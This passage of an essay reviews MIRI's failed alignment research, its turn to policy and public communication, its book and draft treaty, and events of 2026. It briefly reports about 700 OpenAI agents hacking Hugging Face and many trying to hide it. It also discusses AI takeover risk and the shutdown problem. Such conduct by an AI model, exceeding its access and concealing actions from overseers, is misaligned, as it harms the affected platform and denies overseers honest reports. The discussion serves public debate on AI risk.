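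This secrecy delayed useful criticism. When the team finally talked to an outside researcher, he pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left the project earlier if they had come up sooner. This is better evidence that nondisclosure can hide mistakes than anything known about the 2018 directions, though it comes from one small team.

Other members saw the project differently. Jeremy Gillen said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life, and he thought the privacy rules were basically reasonable. But he agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. Peter Barnett was disappointed with the results and thought the team had often lost months on work that Soares did not consider promising, though he also felt he had become much better at seeing why a proposal would fail.

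In a reply included in Raemon, Gillen and Kwa (2023), Soares recalled that he had offered Hebbar money but had been reluctant to give much of his own time, and that they had settled on intermittent attention as a "sad/grudging" compromise. He said that the hopes behind the project had not been his, and that if he had seen a way to solve alignment through concrete experiments on a small language model, he would have been doing them. He added elsewhere that under his agreement with Hebbar, the members were to defer to Hebbar's judgement on privacy rather than his, though perhaps nobody had made this clear to them. Kwa then amended the original account to say that Soares had demanded secrecy in only a couple of cases, but that in practice the team had preferred to ask him.

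### What MIRI's failure says about everyone else

MIRI's failure alone is weak evidence that others will fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 50% chance in 2017 that alignment was too hard for anyone to solve in time. Suppose also that a programme like MIRI's had a 95% chance of failing if alignment was too hard, and an 80% chance if it was not, because most ambitious research fails. Learning that the programme failed then raises the chance that alignment is too hard from 50% to only about 54%. Soares also did not know whether to blame the difficulty of the domain or MIRI's own execution, and poor execution by MIRI would not be evidence that other groups will fail.

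MIRI's reasoning was closer to a process of elimination. Its research leaders were already pessimistic about most other proposals, so when they lost hope in the 2018 directions, they had few approaches left that they thought might work. Their conclusion about the field is therefore only as reliable as their judgement of other people's work, which they had formed before their own programme ended.

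In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky cited only one failed research effort at MIRI, its search for a coherent formula for an agent that lets itself be shut down without trying to cause the shutdown. That problem comes from MIRI's older mathematical work, so outsiders can assess most of the argument without seeing the private research.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Yudkowsky had named as one of the few people trying to have foundational ideas, replied that June in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that there was a good chance that powerful AI would deliberately and irreversibly take power from humanity, that such AI might come soon, and that the world might respond in a totally unproductive way even if everyone recognised the risk. But he expected AI to progress less abruptly than Yudkowsky did, and had more hope for interpretability, the study of what happens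 inside neural networks.

A commenter on *AGI Ruin* explained why the pace of progress matters. In the view the commenter attributed to Christiano and others, no project gets far ahead, and misaligned systems cause visible trouble and smaller disasters before any system can destroy the world. Developers can then learn from these failures, and safety depends more on many improvements in oversight than on one decisive act. The failure of MIRI's 2018 directions is weak evidence about whether this approach would work, because MIRI was looking for an alternative to the kind of systems developers would be learning from.

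In a comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, a reader argued that even gradual improvement could end in a jump to superintelligence, since it would be hard to stop at a system that can do research by itself but is not yet much more competent than people.

A commenter on MIRI's 2024 update raised another objection, estimating that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment and that many of them shared similar basic concepts. A problem can look hopeless to everyone who thinks about it in the same wrong way, and then be solved quickly by someone who thinks about it differently. Late nineteenth-century physicists, for example, spent decades looking for the ether because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest, and even Lorentz and Poincaré, who had many of the key ideas of special relativity, never took the final step.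 The commenter wanted more people to try independent approaches and worried that MIRI was too attached to its own concepts.

The premise that few people had tried to solve alignment is plausible. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* counted about seven researchers on OpenAI's scalable alignment team, in a company of about 400, and found very little research anywhere that addressed the core difficulties. MIRI largely shared the premise. Bensinger said in 2022 that few people were trying to solve the problem at all, and he wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of different angles.

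They disagreed about what such people could achieve. The commenter thought ordinary human researchers might solve alignment within ten years. According to MIRI, Soares and Yudkowsky believed that humanity should find ways to enhance human intelligence before attempting technical alignment. Some of their colleagues were much more optimistic. So few attempts had been made that their failure does not prove the commenter wrong, but this does not show that more attempts would succeed in time.

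Another critic warned that if alignment research appeared to make progress, MIRI would lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. Someone on MIRI's side accepted that risk, replying that if genuine progress turned out not to be very hard, people should trust MIRI less on other subjects too and give more weight to the groups that had judged this better.

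## The move to policy and public communication since 2023

In October 2023 MIRI announced that Malo Bourgon, previously its chief operating officer, was now its chief executive. In a strategy update the following January, Bourgon wrote that MIRI expected to prioritize policy and communication over research from then on, and had begun to do so during 2023. In 2018, by contrast, Soares had insisted that MIRI's work was not outreach.

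### Why MIRI changed course

MIRI said it made this move because it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time and more hope that governments would act. The failure of its own research can explain only the first reason, and only partly. Some staff had also found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, more impressive than they expected. They now thought it more plausible that somebody could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no new algorithmic ideas, which would leave less time for any research.

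The public reaction to AI in 2023 gave MIRI new hope in governments. Until then, MIRI had thought a worldwide agreement so obviously difficult that a technical solution was the better bet, despite little progress. In March, *TIME* published an article by Yudkowsky calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, and it was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Hundreds of AI scientists and public figures, including the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That autumn, Bourgon attended a US Senate forum that Senator Chuck Schumer opened by asking everyone for their probability of a doomsday scenario.

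These events show attention more clearly than agreement. Three of the people who signed the statement ran companies that were building the technology, so a signature did not imply support for a halt. (A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory, which had measured how the *TIME* article affected readers, called its numbers "pretty good".)

The timing suggests that the public reaction set off the change. On its history page, MIRI dates its leaders' pessimism about the research to 2020, but they did not turn to policy for more than two years, while there was no sign that governments might listen. They might still have stayed with research in 2023 if it had been going well. Even then, MIRI presented itself to lawmakers as a research group. In the *Written statement* for the Senate forum, Bourgon (2023) said that MIRI studied "the technical challenges involved in making smarter-than-human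 AI systems safe".

MIRI thought that policy efforts were "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to succeed.

### A halt, or at least an off switch

MIRI's main objective was an international agreement among major governments to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from malicious or careless users. It did not want a permanent halt, and said that never building superintelligence would be an enormous tragedy. Its communication work was mainly a means to achieve the halt. Research remained an objective, but MIRI doubted that technical work would succeed soon enough unless policy gave researchers more time.

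In 2020 Soares had responded to slow research by looking for a faster approach, whereas the new plan was to delay AGI so that research had more time. MIRI had also once counted on an aligned AGI to do the most important job, stopping careless developers, and now it wanted governments to do it.

If governments were not ready to stop, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical controls they would need to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided to. MIRI thought these preparations could become useful after a serious AI accident that did not kill everyone.

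In autumn 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers on when AGI would arrive. The median answer was 9 years, and a majority said less than ten. The mean was 14.6 years, pulled up by one person who said 52. The median implies arrival in 2032, somewhat sooner than the staff's combined estimate made in 2017 had implied.

### What became of the research

Lisa Thiergart of MIRI dissented in a footnote to the update. Thiergart agreed that a push for regulation could help in the short term, but thought MIRI could contribute more through research in the longer run. Thiergart wanted MIRI to do more technical work that regulators could use, such as work on safety standards, and to hire more people to run experiments. Thiergart thought government science advisers and decision-makers at AI companies needed stronger technical arguments more than the public needed philosophical ones, and that influencing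 the companies was more promising than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

In 2024 MIRI set up a Technical Governance Team, which studies how governments could carry out a halt to AI development and check that others were complying. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) mentions a response to a federal request for information on how the government buys AI. According to the next newsletter, *MIRI updates*, the team also sent comments to the US standards agency NIST and to four senators who had proposed a framework for AI risks. The team later wrote a report on verifying international agreements about AI. Aaron Scher, one of its researchers, said the report could apply to domestic rules too.

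This is research in support of regulation, as Thiergart wanted, but there is less sign of the experiments or the attention to companies. Thiergart's caution about quick results has been justified so far, as no government has halted AI development in the nearly three years since. Nobody knows whether the companies would have been easier to persuade.

In January 2024 MIRI said it was continuing its alignment research programmes and expanding the research team, but at the end of June the Agent Foundations researchers left to work independently. According to *MIRI updates*, Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about such work yielding significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella with its own restricted funding, but decided to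 part ways. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" it. Demski had lost much of the year's research time to the decision process, and afterwards to looking for jobs and grants.

One commenter on the newsletter was surprised that MIRI would not even sponsor the team, arguing that a halt is useful because people can use the extra time to work on problems they will eventually have to solve. Someone from MIRI's side replied that it still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in Agent Foundations in particular. Another commenter had drafted an open letter against the decision, but came to support it after talking to the team. This commenter concluded that the researchers would be better off if they could raise their own money and set their own agendas than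 if they stayed in an organisation that did not believe in their work.

That is a good argument for the separation, but it doesn't answer the surprised commenter's point. Soares and Yudkowsky would rather leave alignment to humans with enhanced intelligence, but the same commenter noted that those people would presumably want as much earlier work as possible.

### Speaking bluntly

Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, set out the approach in May 2024 in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*. The main audience was policymakers and their staff. MIRI also wanted to reach the advisers policymakers trust, especially those with national security experience, and the public, whose votes policymakers need. It planned to keep talking to technical people, partly because only they could hold its arguments to a high standard.

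Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic and to stay within what politicians already considered reasonable, but MIRI decided against it. Duleba said that many people at other organisations agreed with MIRI in private but gave a watered-down message in public, which left room for somebody more candid. Audiences also notice when speakers manipulate them. Most importantly, MIRI was asking for such drastic action that it thought policymakers would act only if they really believed that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, "including their children". It feared that ordinary bargaining would reduce any law to an ineffective compromise.

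MIRI planned a new website, a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference. It would leave protests and demonstrations of frightening AI abilities to other groups. It did not want to make Yudkowsky more famous, because his time and energy were already a bottleneck. It hoped to find another spokesperson.

Some readers thought MIRI was putting too little effort into engaging with its informed critics. One argued that MIRI needed arguments that could survive the objections of technical groups with other views, because those groups would be talking to the same policymakers. Another replied that MIRI should concentrate on undecided officials, whose questions would be quite different from those on a technical forum. The two aims conflict less than this exchange suggests, because an official new to the subject can ask a critic for a second opinion.

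### Two objections about credibility

Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, warned that apparent progress on alignment could ruin MIRI's credibility. Dai worried about fake progress as well as real progress, since most people could not tell them apart. If MIRI campaigned loudly and turned out to be wrong, the public might also stop listening to everyone else who wanted a pause. In 2011 Dai had thought MIRI was overconfident about solving alignment quickly, and now suspected it of being overconfident that alignment was hard. Dai nevertheless supported something like a pause, estimating about a 50% chance of disaster from failed alignment and about the same chance of disaster even if alignment succeeded.

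Someone on MIRI's side replied that MIRI did not rest its public case entirely on how hard alignment is. They argued that policymakers can check for themselves that nobody has solved the problem, that experts disagree on how to solve it, and that many leading figures see a serious chance that it won't be solved in time. A claim that a solution is generations away would be much harder for policymakers to check. The respondent also rejected talking more about people misusing a superintelligence they control, because MIRI considered such control very unlikely and feared that governments that believed in it would race to build the system first.

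The answer defends MIRI as long as MIRI makes only modest claims, such as that the problem is unsolved. But MIRI's communications strategy was to say everything it believed, which included much stronger claims.

Another complaint was that nobody could test MIRI's claims before it was too late. A commenter on Duleba's post, who put the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20%, said that a theory that justified MIRI's confidence should also make new predictions about the years before the disaster. The commenter knew of no major MIRI prediction that had come true in 20 years. Another reader replied that scientists can forecast the climate of 2100 without knowing the weather two months ahead. One response was that they also forecast the climate of 2040 and 2070, and that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear on the way. Another reply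 said that Leonardo da Vinci had correctly concluded from watching birds that people could fly, without knowing what an aircraft would look like.

The climate and asteroid examples favour the critic, because in both cases a model that predicts the outcome also predicts the path to it. Leonardo's guess did not need a model of the path, but it was only about what was possible. MIRI claims that a particular outcome is very likely, which requires more evidence.

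### The book

MIRI settled on its public case in 2025. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI will go beyond human abilities, that a superintelligence will very probably be goal-directed and have the wrong goals, and that this would be lethal. They end much more hopefully than Yudkowsky's 2022 posts did, saying that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe. They would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away.

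In September Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller. Its endorsers included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the economist Ben Bernanke, the actress Whoopi Goldberg and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

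Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *Asterisk Magazine*, objected that Yudkowsky's older arguments were about programs written by hand, while the new book reaches the same conclusions about neural networks, which are trained very differently. Duncan Sabien, commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, replied that the type of system had never been central to the argument. Sabien argued that any system powerful enough to do what people want from superintelligence would be very hard to make safe, and that one grown rather than designed would be harder still. He allowed an exception for a particular design that might make reliable alignment possible. The 2018 directions were a search for such a design, so the older theory did once guide a real choice about what to build. After that search failed, very little in AI engineering could change MIRI's conclusion.

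Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) also disagreed with the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay published on the website of the AI company Mechanize. They began by acknowledging that critics of their work expect it to destroy the world.

The governance team helped draft a treaty to accompany the book, then developed it into a draft international agreement. The agreement would use legal prohibitions and several kinds of verification to stop research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. Depending on how regulators interpret these prohibitions, they might cover a search for new foundations for optimization, such as the one MIRI began in 2017. The team believes the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that advances in AI could weaken it. It also believes the political will to adopt it does not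 yet exist.

MIRI said it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence. It also said that its conversations with policymakers had become more productive over the year, and that several members of Congress had told it the book affected their thinking. These conversations were private and reported by MIRI itself, and politicians have little reason to tell a visiting author that a book made no difference. There is firmer evidence that MIRI was able to present its views to policymakers and their advisers. In late 2025 Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and Scher spoke about verification to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers as part of an expert panel.

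### What the new strategy cost

Duleba had expected MIRI to raise funds in 2024, but it did not need to. It had about two years of reserves at the end of that year, according to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024). In late 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and have $10 million left. It planned to spend about $8 million in 2026 and wanted two years' worth in reserve, which left it $6 million short. It set a target of $6 million, including $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and a stretch target of $10 million.

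MIRI was spending nearly as much as in 2020, its highest-spending year, but on very different work. Its 2026 budget assigned $3.2 million to outreach, $2.6 million to operations and $2.3 million to research. The research figure includes most of the governance work, and MIRI said it still did a small amount of technical alignment work in-house. Producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned.

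A commenter on the fundraiser asked for a list of MIRI's recent outputs and what each had cost. Sabien replied that MIRI published no such list because it wanted the freedom to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of success, without having to justify every one, and that secrecy was not the reason. Sabien added that donors who wanted to buy a specific product should give MIRI less. The change of strategy had produced more for donors to look at, including a book and a draft treaty, but MIRI still asked them to trust its judgement about what to try.

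### The alarm of 2026

Public concern about AI rose sharply in 2026. In July about 700 AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and in many cases tried to hide it. On 9 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the heads of leading AI companies then called for a slowdown, which drew still more attention.

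Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that earlier warnings stayed within their own community and mostly faded. In this account, the Hugging Face attack and AI breakthroughs such as a result on the Navier-Stokes equations made people more receptive, and Coxon's resignation then set off widespread fear. In 2024, MIRI had hoped to be ready for roughly this kind of opportunity. But a commenter objected that June that if a halt depended on a frightening event, the event might persuade people by itself, and campaigning beforehand might make no difference. Lambert's account is compatible with both views, since the earlier warnings may have given people words for their fear even if they did not cause it.

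There is one documented link between MIRI and Coxon. Soares said on a podcast that Coxon had contacted him a day or two before resigning, and that he had suggested Coxon organise coworkers instead of quitting. "I'm super glad that he ignored my advice," Soares said, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, an article in *Fortune*. On this evidence, a worried insider wanted to talk to someone at MIRI, but MIRI did not propose the resignation.

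In the same interview, Soares said there was a more than 50% chance that humanity does not have another decade. He said countries should treat rogue superintelligence at least as seriously as nuclear weapons, and that he could imagine supporting air strikes on Canadian data centres if those centres had a real chance of producing a rogue superintelligence. He did not think disaster was inevitable, and he drew some hope from the Hugging Face attack, which let the public see some of what he had been warning about and apparently did no permanent damage.

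Some politicians now want something close to what MIRI has asked for since 2023. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law, and *Reason* reported in November that Casar was calling a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress. The overlap with MIRI's aims does not show that MIRI influenced the bill. The clearest sign of MIRI's influence in Congress is a smaller one, from January, when Representative Brad Sherman held up the book in the chamber, as Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recalled in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*.

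In late 2025 MIRI planned to produce less new material in 2026, help others explain the danger to their own audiences, and respond faster to the news. It has since started AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis. It has also published a policy statement by Scher, endorsed by Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky, and a memo collecting evidence that China is willing to cooperate on governing AI. This evidence counters the common objection that China would never join a halt, although publicly stating willingness is a much smaller commitment than accepting inspections.

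In November MIRI launched an advertising campaign called "Do Not Accept", with a video meant for cinemas and plans for outdoor advertising in New York. The forum user rcc (2026) complained in *rcc's Shortform* that the video never defines superintelligence or explains why it would kill anyone, so it persuades viewers only that extinction is bad. Another user thought the video was fine, because plenty of people already distrust AI companies and have heard the idea. MIRI may be able to find out who is right, since it had said a year earlier that it needed to hire somebody to measure which of its messages work.
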